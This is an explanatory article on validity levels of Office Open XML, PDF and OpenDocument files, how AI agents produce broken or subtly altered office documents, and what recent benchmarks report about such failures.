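# Do the files open? Validity, corruption and interoperability in grading AI-made office documents

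## What makes an office file valid?

Office documents are word-processing files, spreadsheets, slide decks and PDFs. AI agents, which are language models that run programs and edit files on a user's behalf, now deliver these documents as finished work. Apart from PDFs, most office documents use Office Open XML (OOXML), the format behind .docx, .xlsx and .pptx files. Microsoft made it the default in Office 2007, and ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, adopted it as ISO/IEC 29500 in 2008. An OOXML file can contain the right words and figures and still fail to open in Word, or open only after a message that offers to repair it. Whether such a file is valid depends on the test used, and different tests do not always give the same result.

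Developers score agents' files to compare models and to train them, since reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. A grader is the person, language model or program that gives the score, usually by following a rubric, a list of requirements with points for each. A verifier is code that checks the delivered file and returns a verdict or a score. The verifier in *Mind the Gap* (2026), a benchmark based on a standardized office-skills exam, applies 20 to 70 criteria to each task. One criterion awards 0.8 points if a certain phrase in a Word document has the prescribed font. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) uses language models as graders instead. It splits each reference answer about an office file into yes-or-no claims, and several models judge a response against every claim. Some checks act as gates, so failing one sets the whole score to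 zero. In *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a file must pass all the usability checks for its task, about two on average, before the roughly twenty weighted items on the work itself count.

### Inside the package

An OOXML file is a ZIP archive. If you change a Word document's extension from .docx to .zip, any archive program will list its contents. In the standard, the archive is called a package and each file inside it is called a part. ISO/IEC's *Document description and processing languages* (2021), the standard's volume on packaging, defines a part as a stream of bytes with a name and a media type. A relationship connects the package, or one of its parts, to another part or to something outside the package.

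Two kinds of file describe the package's contents and how they connect. The first, [Content_Types].xml, gives the media type of every part, either by extension (all .png files are PNG images) or by name. The second kind, relationship files, end in .rels and sit in folders named _rels. The top-level relationship file points to the main part: the text of a Word document, the workbook of a spreadsheet, or the presentation part of a slide deck. Further relationships link the main part to styles, headers, comments, worksheets or slides. Images and other media are stored as ordinary files in their own formats, such as JPEG or PNG.

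*Walkthrough*, Microsoft's early guide to the format (Ehrli, 2006), explains that the parts of a Word file can be renamed and moved between folders almost at will, provided that the relationships pointing to them are updated. Apache OpenOffice Wiki's *OOXML/WordProcessingML* accordingly tells programmers to find the main part through its relationship and never to rely on its usual name, word/document.xml. A verifier that requires that name will reject some valid files.

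A program that adds a picture by editing the package directly must make four things agree. In Microsoft's *Simple wordprocessingML document (video demo)*, the markup for the picture contains only an identifier, rId4, which the main part's relationship file links to image1.jpg. The content-types list needs a new line for the extension .jpg, and the image itself has to be in the archive. A hyperlink works the same way, except that its relationship marks the target as external.

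### The smallest Word document

The full Office Open XML specification runs to more than six thousand pages, according to the Library of Congress' *DOCX Transitional (Office Open XML), ISO 29500:2008-2016, ECMA-376, Editions 1-5*. But a working Word document needs only three files, each described in *Creating Documents*, a guide by the developers of the open-source OOXML renderer SuperDoc.

[Content_Types].xml has three entries. Files ending in .rels are relationship files; files ending in .xml are XML of no particular kind; and word/document.xml, by way of exception, is the main part of a word-processing document. The second file, _rels/.rels, contains a single relationship. Its target is word/document.xml, and its type, officeDocument, marks that part as the place to start reading. The third is word/document.xml itself. Apart from an opening declaration and the namespace (a fixed identifier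 for the vocabulary that the prefix w stands for), it can be as short as this:

```
<w:document>
  <w:body>
    <w:p>
      <w:r><w:t>Quarterly report</w:t></w:r>
    </w:p>
  </w:body>
</w:document>
```

The p element is a paragraph, r is a run, and t is the text. A run is a stretch of text with uniform formatting, so a sentence with one bold word in the middle normally takes three runs. Microsoft's *Structure of a WordprocessingML document* lists the same five elements as the minimum for a valid document.

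All other parts, including styles, settings, font table and document properties, are formally optional, but Word's response depends on which part is missing. docxperiments' *Minor Files* describes a hobbyist's test of deleting parts from an ordinary document. Without the styles part, Word opened the file with no message, but the formatting changed. Without the theme part, which holds the color and font scheme, Word had to repair the file first. Without _rels/.rels, the file did not open. The notes don't give the version of Word or say whether the references to the deleted parts were also removed. The references probably matter, since Nexus Security's *A Casual Overview of DOCX* warns that a leftover reference to a missing part is enough for Word to treat a file as corrupt. SuperDoc advises starting from a document that Word has saved, because it already contains the parts that Word expects.

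### Eight levels of validity

Between a file that merely exists and a document that a client can work on, there are at least eight things to check:

1. The file exists and has the right type.
2. The ZIP archive is intact.
3. The package's parts, content types and relationships agree.
4. The XML obeys the schema, the formal rules on which elements may appear where.
5. Rules outside the schema hold: identifiers are unique and references resolve.
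6. The native application, usually Word, Excel or PowerPoint, opens the file without an error or a repair prompt.
7. The document displays and calculates as intended.
8. The client can edit it and save it again.

A .docx extension is weak evidence that a file is valid, since an agent can save plain text with that extension. Checking the first bytes is better, because an ordinary ZIP archive starts with the letters PK. But a file that lost its second half in transfer would still pass this check, even though it is missing the archive's directory, which is stored at the end.

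An intact archive is not necessarily a valid document. Microsoft warns programmers that Word 2007 reports an internal error if they zip the enclosing folder instead of its contents. The archive is undamaged and unpacks normally, but [Content_Types].xml is one folder too deep.

A file whose parts and relationships agree can still be invalid. ISO/IEC calls conformance to the packaging rules "purely syntactic", and the same rules can package things that are not office documents at all. Checking whether the main part contains proper Word markup requires the schema. Microsoft's *Validate Open XML Documents using the Open XML SDK 2.0* makes a document invalid on purpose by placing a text element directly in a paragraph instead of in a run. The XML is well formed, meaning that every tag closes properly, but it breaks the schema. The demonstration with the picture contains another example by accident.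 It dates from 2006, before the standard was final, and calls the root element wordDocument, while the standard uses document. An agent that copied it today would write markup that fails schema validation.

The Library of Congress notes that the XML Schema language cannot fully express all the binding rules for .docx. For example, if the main text cites footnote 7, the footnote is stored in a different part of the file, so checking the main text alone will not show whether it exists. Similarly, two slides in a deck must not share an identifier. Microsoft's *Finding Open XML Errors with Open XML SDK Validation* therefore treats schema validation and "semantic" validation as separate checks within the Open XML SDK, Microsoft's programming library for these formats.

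Passing both does not guarantee that Word will open the file. Microsoft's *Creating Valid Open XML Documents by Using the Validation Tools*, written for a 2009 preview of the SDK, says that the validator misses some errors. Word also has limits that the standard lacks. For example, the standard permits tab sizes wider than any printed page, but Word 2007 and Word 2010 handle only a narrower range, according to Microsoft's *Interoperability and Implementation Notes* (2011). Office also departs from the standard in some places and extends it in others, and Microsoft publishes a list of these differences. Level 6, or openability for short, is therefore always relative to a specific version of a specific application.

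A valid file can still have a poor layout or show out-of-date numbers. Microsoft's *Open XML SDK for Office design considerations* states that the library does no Word layout and no Excel recalculation, so a clean validation report doesn't show whether either would come out right. A spreadsheet stores each formula alongside its last result, called the cached value. Neither an out-of-date cached value nor an unhelpful number format breaks a structural rule. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, describes a budget cell that stores 1,000,000 but shows $1,000 because its format divides by a thousand. The file is valid and opens normally, but many text-extraction programs would give a language model 1,000,000, while a person reading the sheet in Excel sees $1,000.

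A file can look right and still be hard to edit. Word can build a table of contents from headings and rebuild it when the text changes, but only if the headings use heading styles. The format does not require these styles, so an agent can make headings by enlarging and bolding ordinary paragraphs, and type the contents page by hand. The printed result will look the same, but the contents page will not update when the client adds a chapter. A slide deck made of full-page pictures is a cruder example, because every slide looks right but has no text to correct.

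### Strict, Transitional and Microsoft's extensions

"Obeys the schema" is ambiguous because ISO/IEC 29500 has two variants. According to ISO/IEC (2016), one aim of the standard is to represent faithfully the documents that Microsoft Office had already produced, back to Office 97. The Transitional variant keeps old markup for that purpose, and the Strict variant omits it. The Save As menu has offered both since Word 2013, according to Antenna House's *What is Office Open XML (OOXML)?*, but Transitional is the usual choice. In early 2017 the Library of Congress knew of no word processor outside Microsoft's that could write Strict files, and found that Google Docs and LibreOffice declared their new documents Transitional even when the documents contained no old markup. The two variants use different namespaces, so a verifier has to identify the variant before it applies a schema, and one that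 supported only Strict would reject nearly every .docx in circulation.

Microsoft has also added features since 2007 that the standard does not define. The standard allows for them through a mechanism called Markup Compatibility and Extensibility. The Library of Congress' *Markup Compatibility and Extensibility* gives the example of a glow effect on text. The effect has its own namespace, with the prefix w14, which the document declares "ignorable" so that an older program can skip the glow and still show the words. A document can also carry alternative versions of the same content for programs with different abilities. Microsoft's *1.3 Structure Overview (Synopsis)* states that Word documents with these extensions still conform to ISO/IEC 29500. This holds for software that processes the compatibility markup first. A schema check that skips this step has no rules for the added elements and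 can report errors in a file that Word has just saved. The Library of Congress adds that such features cause interoperability problems more often than features in the standard proper.

### PDF and OpenDocument

A PDF is a single file of numbered objects (pages, fonts, images) with a table that records where each object begins. It has no ZIP package or XML parts, so levels 2 to 5 become questions about whether that table is right and whether the objects refer to one another properly. A PDF fixes its page layout in advance, which removes much of the uncertainty about display but leaves the client little to edit. It can still depend on a font that it does not contain. PDF/A, a restricted family of PDF standards for archives, is designed to be self-contained, and ADAH's *Acceptable File Formats Guide* (2014), from Alabama's state archives, notes that PDF/A excludes audio, video and JavaScript.

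OpenDocument is much closer to OOXML. It is the native format of LibreOffice, with the extensions .odt, .ods and .odp, and is also an ISO/IEC standard (Library of Congress, 2016). Like an OOXML file, an OpenDocument file is a ZIP archive of XML files. Its text is in content.xml, and it has a manifest listing its contents where OOXML has a content-types list. The same eight levels apply, but the rules differ at levels 3 to 5. Conversion between the two formats is imperfect because they model documents differently. According to the Library of Congress, simple documents convert well, but users should not expect an identical file after converting to the other format and back. Tracked changes, tables within tables and the numbering of nested lists are among the features most at risk.

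### Two senses of "corrupt"

None of the eight levels covers whether the content is correct, which is easy to miss because "corrupt" has two meanings. In ordinary computing, a corrupt file has a broken archive or faulty markup, and the program won't open it or offers to repair it. Researchers who study AI agents also use the word for a file that opens normally but whose content has become wrong. An invoice whose total has lost a digit, for example, opens without any warning.

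Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, use "corrupt" to mean altering a document's content. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 work environments built on real documents, covering 52 professional domains from accounting to crystallography. Each editing task has an inverse. For example, a model might split a ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back in date order in a fresh session. Perfect work would restore the original, so the researchers don't need a reference answer. They parse the document before and after and compute a similarity between 0 and 1, using a separate scoring function for each domain. In a recipe, changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score substantially, but rewriting it as 0.2 kilograms doesn't affect it. Ten consecutive round trips, each consisting of an edit and its inverse, make 20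 interactions.

After those 20 interactions, the 19 models had degraded the documents by half on average. The three best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, finished at 80.9, 73.1 and 71.5 out of 100, and the study's headline figure of about 25 percent is their average loss. A few round trips that each lost ten points or more accounted for about 80 percent of the total damage. Weaker models mainly deleted content. For the frontier models, the larger share of the damage was content that was still there but wrong, which a reader is less likely to notice than a gap. Tools for editing files and running code did not help, and GPT 5.4 finished slightly lower with them, at 68.3.

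These results come from a stress test. Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* puts the loss for strong models at roughly 19 to 34 percent and emphasizes that the tool setup was simple, whereas commercial systems add checks between steps. The results also become outdated quickly. Laban and colleagues report that the scores of OpenAI's models on this benchmark rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between GPT 4o and GPT 5.4.

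The more important limit for office files is that the researchers chose domains whose standard document type is plain, unencoded text, such as subtitle files and accounting ledgers. The main experiment therefore involved no ZIP packages or relationships, and no file had to open in Word or Excel. The 25 percent figure measures altered content, not how often an agent's .docx or .xlsx fails to open.

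## How do AI agents break office files, and how often?

Most damage happens when a program saves a file, so it matters how an agent writes one. On a computer with Microsoft Office, the agent can control Word, Excel or PowerPoint through COM, an interface that lets one program operate another, and the application itself saves the file. Elsewhere, such as on a Linux server, agents usually write Python code that either calls a library such as python-docx, openpyxl or python-pptx, or unzips the file, edits the XML directly and zips it again.

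AI agents have a standard method for editing office files, which is to edit the XML inside them directly. Smithery, a directory of add-ons for AI agents, hosts a copy of Anthropic's instructions to its model Claude for handling Word documents. Under these instructions, Claude should unzip the document, edit word/document.xml in place without reformatting it, zip the contents again and run a validation script. Agents need this method because software libraries for editing these files cover only part of the format. For example, python-docx has long lacked functions for tracked changes.

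*WordInferBench* (Ding, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested six coding agents on 280 formatting edits to real Word documents, each worded three ways, for 840 tasks per agent. All the agents could use Word's COM interface, but when the researchers read through failed runs, they found that some agents had unzipped the document and edited the XML directly. The edit could look correct but leave the repacked file malformed, and Word may then reject the file, or open it and silently discard the change. One cause they describe is an XML library that renames namespace prefixes.

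### A renamed prefix, step by step

A document saved by Word starts with a root element like the one below. MAIN, COMPAT and WORD2010 stand for much longer identifiers.

```
<w:document xmlns:w="MAIN" xmlns:mc="COMPAT"
            xmlns:w14="WORD2010" mc:Ignorable="w14">
```

Each xmlns entry declares a prefix for one namespace. The last attribute, mc:Ignorable, is set to one of those prefixes, w14, which stands for the Word 2010 features that older programs may skip.

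Suppose an agent loads this document with ElementTree, the XML module that comes with Python, corrects one word in a paragraph and saves.

1. On loading, ElementTree replaces the prefix in every element and attribute name with the full identifier, and does not keep the prefix.
2. On saving, it makes up new prefixes (ns0, ns1 and so on) and declares only those namespaces that some element or attribute name uses.
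3. The value "w14" is neither an element name nor an attribute name. ElementTree treats it as ordinary text and writes it back unchanged.

The root element now looks like this:

```
<ns0:document xmlns:ns0="MAIN" xmlns:ns1="COMPAT"
              ns1:Ignorable="w14">
```

The document no longer declares the w14 prefix. If it uses Word 2010 features further down, their namespace gets a new prefix such as ns2, but mc:Ignorable still refers to w14.

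In most XML the renaming does no harm, because only the prefix changes and the namespace stays the same (Zgoda, 2005, *ElementTree Namespace Prefixes*). OOXML is an exception because it also puts prefixes inside attribute values. *Developer Troubleshooting*, cljdoc's notes for programmers who work with OOXML, says that the Ignorable attribute must contain valid prefixes, but that many XML processors hide the prefixes after parsing. It adds that Word will not open a file with invalid prefixes in Ignorable, although LibreOffice will.

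Other libraries can cause the same fault. *Namespace disappearing on save of cloned/edited docx* describes a case in docx4j, a Java library. The document held a picture in alternative versions, one of them marked Requires="wpg", which meant that a program had to support the namespace declared as wpg to use it. docx4j left out that declaration when it saved the file, and Word reported unreadable content.

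Word's error messages sometimes give the exact location of a fault. In *Trouble copying headers*, a thread on a software company's support forum, Word reports that it cannot open the file, gives "Undeclared prefix" as the reason, and locates the fault at line 1, column 3184 of header1.xml. That helps a programmer, but a client who only wanted a report can do little with it. Often there is less to go on. In *How to add tracked change to xml in docx file programatically*, on Microsoft's help forum, matsuo_basho (2025) describes editing document.xml with ElementTree and zipping the package again. The script ran, but Word could not open the result. Nobody on the page confirmed the cause, though renamed prefixes would produce this symptom.

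Giving ElementTree a list of the original prefixes solves only part of the problem, because ElementTree still omits the declaration of any namespace that no element or attribute name uses. The Python library lxml keeps both the prefixes and the declarations. Editing the XML as plain text also works, since it leaves the root element as Word wrote it.

### Faults that cause an error or a repair prompt

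If an agent adds a JPEG to a Word document but doesn't declare the .jpg content type in [Content_Types].xml, Word typically refuses to open the document or offers to recover it. The client may lose access to all the text because of an error with one image.

**Duplicate identifiers.** Agents often build a new slide by copying an old one. If the copy keeps the original's identifier in the deck's slide list, PowerPoint reports a problem with the content and offers to repair the presentation. A common python-pptx workaround for deleting a slide takes it off the list but leaves its part in the package, and the library can then write two parts under the same file name. If two tables in an Excel workbook have the same name, Excel offers to recover what it can, and the recovered workbook may be missing a table.

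**Relationships to missing parts.** An agent may delete an image file to make a document smaller but leave behind the relationship that points to it. Sometimes the text refers to rId9 but the relationship file stops at rId8. Depending on what is missing, the client shows an error, a repair prompt, or an empty frame where the picture should be. According to cljdoc, Word also will not open a package if the path of any ZIP entry contains "../", the notation for going up one folder.

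Some files fail to open because their extension doesn't match their contents. A script can write comma-separated text to a file named report.xlsx without any error in Python, but Excel can't open the file and shows an error that the format or extension is not valid. Excel also can't open an ordinary workbook saved as .xlsm, the extension for workbooks with macros. The archive is intact, but its content-types list still describes a workbook without macros.

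**Truncated or empty output.** If a time limit stops the agent while it is saving a document, the file's ZIP archive lacks its directory, and Word reports the file as corrupt. A script that crashes earlier may leave an empty file, no file, or an unchanged copy of the input. The unchanged copy would pass a check that only tests whether the file opens.

### Damage without a warning

The openpyxl library reads a workbook into its own set of objects and, on saving, builds a new package from them. Anything it has no object for is lost, including text boxes and other drawn shapes, slicers (clickable filter buttons), and some newer kinds of drop-down list and conditional formatting. Python prints a warning for several of these features, but the client never sees it. Excel opens the workbook normally, and the client may not notice until weeks later that a cell's drop-down list is gone. python-docx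 and python-pptx lose less because they keep the original XML in memory and write back the parts they don't support.

The library also saves formulas without cached values, so a total can come out blank in other software, as *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, notes in its grading instructions. An agent that tries to avoid this may go back to editing XML by hand. In one run from *SkillFlow* (2026), a benchmark of agents that build up reusable skills, an agent patched a workbook's XML to keep both the formulas and their cached values. Excel normally stores text in a separate part, sharedStrings.xml, and each text cell holds only a number that refers to an entry there. This workbook had its text in the cells and no sharedStrings.xml. The run's record describes the first patch as fragile, and the agent then switched to a simpler approach.

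A smaller but very visible error is the loss of spaces between words. XML software may drop a space at the start or end of a text element unless the element has the attribute xml:space="preserve", and cljdoc lists missing spaces as a known result. For example, if a bold word ends one run and the next run begins with a space, "**Total** revenue" can become "**Total**revenue".

Agents can also change parts of the document they weren't asked to edit. Ding and colleagues compared everything their software could read outside the target object with the original. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 left all of it intact in 90.6 percent of its 840 tasks, and Codex with GPT-5.5 did so in 62.7 percent. The failures included changed text, formatting that spread to unrelated objects, and altered structure. Any of these can occur without causing an error when the client opens the file.

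### How often files arrive broken

The best-known figure is already history. In October 2025 Scale, a company that supplies training data for AI, and the Center for AI Safety released the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields. The median project had taken a human professional about 11.5 hours. The best agent of the time, Manus, completed 2.5 percent of the projects to an acceptable standard. The researchers then sorted hundreds of failed submissions by what had gone wrong:

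- 45.6 percent were below professional quality.
- 35.7 percent were incomplete or malformed, for example a truncated video or an empty folder.
- 17.6 percent had corrupt, unusable or empty files.
- 14.8 percent were inconsistent from one file to the next.

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because one submission could have several faults. The 17.6 percent is a share of failed submissions, but so few succeeded that the share of all submissions would be only slightly lower. The figure also covers more than office documents, since the projects included architecture, audio and product design. A video that will not play counts the same as a workbook that will not open.

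Newer benchmarks are closer to office work, but most count something broader or narrower than damaged files. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) puts agents that found the right values but formatted them wrongly in the same failure category as agents that produced no valid file. *EditPPT* (Kim, Jung and Choo, 2026) groups missing, unchanged and unreadable slide decks together as unsuccessful.

Missing files are the easiest failure to count. *EvoCowork* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested two models, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and the Chinese model GLM 5.3, on 240 office tasks. Each model worked in four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the agent left out a required file. There were 60 tasks of each kind, and the mixed tasks asked for several files that had to agree with one another.

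| Model and harness | Slides | Word | Excel | Mixed | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 0.0 | 25.0 | 11.7 | 10.0 | 11.7 |
| Sonnet 5, OpenCode | 1.7 | 21.7 | 18.3 | 26.7 | 17.1 |
| Sonnet 5, OpenHands | 0.0 | 23.3 | 6.7 | 11.7 | 10.4 |
| Sonnet 5, mini-SWE-agent | 20.0 | 35.0 | 21.7 | 20.0 | 24.2 |
| GLM 5.3, Claude Code | 15.0 | 16.7 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 11.7 |
| GLM 5.3, OpenCode | 45.0 | 42.4 | 46.7 | 86.7 | 55.2 |
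| GLM 5.3, OpenHands | 65.0 | 41.7 | 66.7 | 51.7 | 56.3 |
| GLM 5.3, mini-SWE-agent | 28.3 | 21.7 | 23.3 | 26.7 | 25.0 |

OpenHands had both the lowest overall rate of missing files, with Sonnet 5, and the highest, with GLM 5.3. In Claude Code, the two models had the same rate. The rate therefore depends heavily on the combination of model and harness, and is a poor guide to how well a model understands the .docx format. The table also doesn't count files that exist but that Word or Excel would refuse to open.

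At the other extreme, *ReFigBench* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found no validity failures when agents rebuilt 1,000 figures from scientific papers as editable PowerPoint slides. Ten combinations of model, harness and method produced 10,000 files, and every file opened, contained exactly one slide and rendered as an image. The task made validity easy to achieve because each agent created a single new slide and had no existing deck to damage. The valid slides weren't necessarily easy to edit. With a specialized slide-making toolchain, the median slide had no connectors, the lines that stay attached to boxes when a user moves the boxes. When the agents wrote the code directly, the median was between 15 and 42 connectors, depending on the model and harness.

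### Fifty hard tasks and no complete success

OfficeEditBench tests the harder job of changing existing files. *The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) presents 170 tasks, each with a contract that lists what must change and what must stay the same. In one task, a workbook gives California's electricity total as 20,705,477 megawatt-hours instead of 20,075,477. The agent has to correct the workbook, a chart in a slide deck and the conclusions that depend on the total, without changing the raw records or the figures for other states.

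The benchmark has 50 easy tasks with one file each, 70 medium tasks, and 50 hard tasks that each involve a workbook, a slide deck and a Word document. In the hard tasks, the workbooks have 160,000 to 220,000 rows, the decks have more than 100 slides, and the documents have roughly 90 to 100 pages. Three commercial products (WorkBuddy, Doubao and OpenAI's Codex) attempted all the tasks, for a total of 510 results.

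On the hard tasks, WorkBuddy delivered 46 complete sets of three valid packages, Doubao 50 and Codex 49. None of these 145 sets met its full contract. The other five attempts, four by WorkBuddy and one by Codex, were missing outputs, so no delivered file in the hard tier was recorded as having a damaged package. In the easy tier, the published scores imply that 149 of 150 outputs were readable.

These counts somewhat overstate how well the products did. Doubao's hard results come from a final version after reruns and corrections, and WorkBuddy's easy results include retries, so they don't show how often a first attempt yields valid files. The zero success rate, on the other hand, may understate the quality of the work. Each set of files delivered by Codex or Doubao had to pass all of its 34 to 63 checks. All 49 of Codex's sets, 45 of Doubao's and 34 of WorkBuddy's failed the check that unrelated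 text in the Word document was unchanged. But some of the benchmark's checks are too strict. In a medium task, the checker rejected a chart that showed the exact approved value because the reference answer used a rounded figure that was off by 23 megawatt-hours.

Readable files could still contain unwanted changes. In eight easy workbooks, Codex made every requested edit correctly, but a hidden sheet named Lists had become visible. Of Doubao's 20 easy slide decks, 19 earned credit only for being readable, because their structure no longer matched the originals closely enough for the checker to compare them. Whether a person would have found those decks acceptable is unknown.

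### Have broken files become rarer?

Files so damaged that no program can read them have probably become rarer. In late 2025, about one in six failed submissions to the Remote Labor Index had a corrupt, unusable or empty file. In 2026, there were no recorded cases of a damaged package in either the 10,000 slides or the 150 hard editing attempts. *Mind the Gap*, the office-skills exam, suggests that one reason is that agents can run their code and correct it. When models had to write a program in one go without running it, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, produced code that ran without error in 61.5 percent of the 200 tasks. Claude Code and Codex, which could run and correct their code, reached 98 and 99 percent. They also had more tools, including COM, so correcting errors may not explain the whole gain.

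Repeated correction can also make a document worse. On 23 of the 200 tasks, Codex scored lower than a single attempt by the same model, and the researchers found that successive changes had sometimes corrupted a document that already worked.

The trend is still uncertain because no two of these studies used the same tasks, file types and checks. The Remote Labor Index covered whole freelance projects, while ReFigBench required one slide, so an agent could do well on ReFigBench and still fail on the Remote Labor Index. Missing files remain common, since no combination in EvoCowork had a missing-file rate below 10 percent.

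### Valid packages that Word may refuse

The bigger gap in the evidence is what "valid" means in these counts. The document with the renamed prefix has an intact ZIP archive, a complete content-types list, working relationships and well-formed XML. A checker that looks only at those things would count it as valid, but Word would not open it. The same is true of a deck in which two slides share an identifier, because each part is well formed on its own. The package count doesn't involve opening the files in Word, Excel or PowerPoint, so 145 valid sets out of 150 could mean that Office opens all 145 or considerably fewer.

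Wu and Wu state that they did not systematically check the agents' outputs in native applications. In their construction records, they mention opening only two files in PowerPoint, both of which were reference answers. They have proposed, but not yet done, a follow-up in which two reviewers would examine 72 results, including whether the files open and recalculate in the native application.

WordInferBench comes closest to supplying the missing number, since its scoring software read each output through Word 2024. Ding and colleagues do not report how many files Word failed to open, but their appendix allows a rough upper limit for some kinds of task. Six agents attempted 19 edits to the margins inside table cells, each in three wordings, which makes 342 outputs. Of these, 297 could be scored and 45 (13 percent) could not. The same calculation for 23 edits to the layout of SmartArt diagrams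 gives 11 unscorable outputs out of 414, or just under 3 percent. Human editors who did the cell-margin tasks in Word produced 171 outputs, all of which could be scored.

Word refused to open at most 13 and 3 percent of the agents' outputs in these two groups, since a file it refuses cannot be scored. The true rates may be much lower, because an output could also be unscorable if the agent reached its ten-minute limit or never saved a file. Software that controls Word can suppress repair prompts, so a client who opens some of the scored files may still see a prompt to repair them.

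## Why does some software accept a file that Word or Excel rejects?

The document with the renamed prefix opens in LibreOffice but not in Word. Differences like this have four common causes. Some software reads only part of a file and never reaches the fault. Some XML parsers continue after an error. Some programs repair a file without notifying the user. Word, Excel and PowerPoint also enforce rules that the published schema doesn't contain.

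A script that unzips a .docx and extracts the text from word/document.xml will work even if a header is damaged, but Word needs the header to display the page. The usual Python libraries read more, but still only a fraction of the format. Li found that python-docx can read 122 kinds of XML element, python-pptx 179 and openpyxl 682, while the standard defines thousands of elements and attributes.

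The XML standard requires a parser to stop normal processing when it meets malformed markup, but many parsers also have a recovery mode. Suppose an agent writes "Profit & loss" into a text element. XML requires the ampersand to appear as `&amp;`, so Word can't open the document. The lxml parser also stops by default, but in recovery mode it drops the ampersand and returns the rest of the text. Beautiful Soup, which many scripts use to read web pages and XML, turns recovery on when it parses XML with lxml, so a checker built that way would miss the error.

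In *PDF Mayhem* (2018), Lehtonen, Helin and colleagues opened deliberately damaged PDFs in Adobe's Acrobat Reader. The program displayed an error for some files and repaired others as it opened them. The only sign of a repair was a prompt to save the document when they closed it.

Programmers usually discover the unwritten rules by trial and error. According to cljdoc, the root element of a Word document's numbering part needs an Ignorable attribute, even if the attribute is empty. Word also won't open a file with a namespace prefix that begins with "xml", such as xml123. The XML namespace specification reserves such prefixes, but software that follows it must not treat them as a fatal error, and LibreOffice opens the file. Word is sometimes more lenient than its standard. According to Microsoft, the standard treats custom XML markup without a namespace as an error unless the document contains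 a certain setting, but Word accepts the markup without the setting if the document has no attached schema and no other custom markup.

### What each program reads, ignores and rejects

python-docx loads every part of a package that it can reach through relationships. It identifies elements by their full namespace. A copy of its source code kept by GeneNetwork, a genetics project, contains a table that pairs each usual prefix with its identifier, so the library reads both w:p and ns0:p as a paragraph. According to its documentation, *Working with Documents*, content that python-docx cannot edit will still load and save. It also loads and saves many faults. If an agent puts text directly in a paragraph instead of in a run, python-docx loads the document without an error but omits the stray text when a script reads the paragraph.

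python-docx does reject some damaged files. It won't load a document with a picture whose type is missing from [Content_Types].xml, or a file that isn't a ZIP archive. The error message for a non-ZIP file is misleading. Unstructured's *feat(docx): differentiate no-file from not-ZIP*, a code change by a company that makes document-extraction software, explains that python-docx raises the same error when the file doesn't exist. A script that relies on this error can't distinguish an agent that delivered nothing from one that saved plain text as .docx.

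python-docx also stops at a relationship to a missing part, and sometimes it looks for a part that was never supposed to exist. In one bug report listed in Ecosyste.ms' *python-openxml/python-docx issues and pull requests*, a document had an internal link to `#_top`. The library looked for a file called word/#_top in the archive and gave up when it found none. A later proposal in the Ecosyste.ms list would make it skip such links.

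**python-pptx** shares its package-loading code with python-docx, according to Unstructured, but treats missing parts differently. Some programs set a relationship's target to NULL instead of deleting the relationship, and python-pptx used to stop loading a deck when it reached one of these. In a GitHub thread republished by Lightrun, a developer says the library now ignores any relationship whose part it can't find, but that this won't help if the deck has really lost a part. Such a deck loads in Python, but PowerPoint may still offer to repair it. python-pptx also reads a deck in which two slides share an identifier, because it finds slides through their relationships.

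The code that **openpyxl** uses to read worksheets skips any sheet whose part is missing from the archive, without a warning. If a workbook lists the sheets Summary, Data and Notes but the part for Data is missing, openpyxl returns what looks like an ordinary workbook with two sheets. The same code does issue a warning when it discards a comment from a merged cell. openpyxl is strict about values, however. It turns each element it supports into a Python object of a set type, and one element that doesn't fit can stop the whole workbook from loading.

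**LibreOffice** converts the file into its own document model and ignores anything the model can't represent. It offers to repair a damaged ZIP archive, but it ignores many faults in the XML. cljdoc lists three that stop Word but not LibreOffice: a prefix beginning with "xml", an invalid prefix in Ignorable, and "../" in the path of an archive entry. However, LibreOffice won't open a package whose relationship file uses a namespace prefix, which ElementTree adds if an agent uses it to edit that file. cljdoc doesn't record what Word does with such a file, and its list gives no version numbers.

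Because LibreOffice tolerates some faults that Excel doesn't, testing only in LibreOffice can miss them. In *Broken xlsx*, Chris used openpyxl to add an image to a workbook. The workbook opened "perfectly fine" in LibreOffice but caused a warning in Excel for Microsoft 365.

**The Open XML SDK validator** checks the markup against the rules for a version of Office the programmer selects, and lists the errors with their locations. It is fast enough to run in bulk. One developer, writing on Microsoft's documentation site, used a program to alter thousands of Word documents and validated each one to check that the code had not broken it. Unlike a plain schema check, the SDK supports the compatibility markup. Microsoft's *MarkupCompatibilityAttributes.Ignorable Property* documents how programs can read and set Ignorable.

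### One broken prefix, seven results

In the document with the renamed prefixes, Ignorable still contains "w14", but nothing in the file defines that prefix. In *stylesWithEffects / musings*, an exchange between members of the standard's committee, Doug Mahugh of Microsoft quotes the rule for ignorable namespaces to Brown (2010). A program that doesn't understand such a namespace has to act as if that namespace's elements and attributes did not exist, and must not generate an error. To follow the rule, the program first has to identify the namespace the prefix stands for. Word fails at this step, but software that never reads Ignorable skips it.

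The results for Word and LibreOffice in the table below come from cljdoc. The others follow from how each program handles names. Those for python-pptx and openpyxl would apply if the same fault occurred in a slide and a worksheet, respectively.

| Software | Result | If the software saves the file again |
|---|---|---|
| python-docx | Loads, all text readable | The fault remains |
| python-pptx | Loads | The fault remains |
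| openpyxl | Loads | The fault disappears, because openpyxl writes a new worksheet |
| LibreOffice | Opens | The fault disappears, because LibreOffice writes a new package |
| Open XML SDK validator | Should report an undefined prefix | Does not apply |
| Plain schema validator | Reports the Ignorable attribute, as it would in a sound file | Does not apply |
| Word | Does not open the file | Does not apply |

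An agent that checks its work with python-docx could therefore open, edit, save and reopen this document many times without seeing an error. Converting the document to .docx again through LibreOffice repairs the prefix by accident, though it may change other things.

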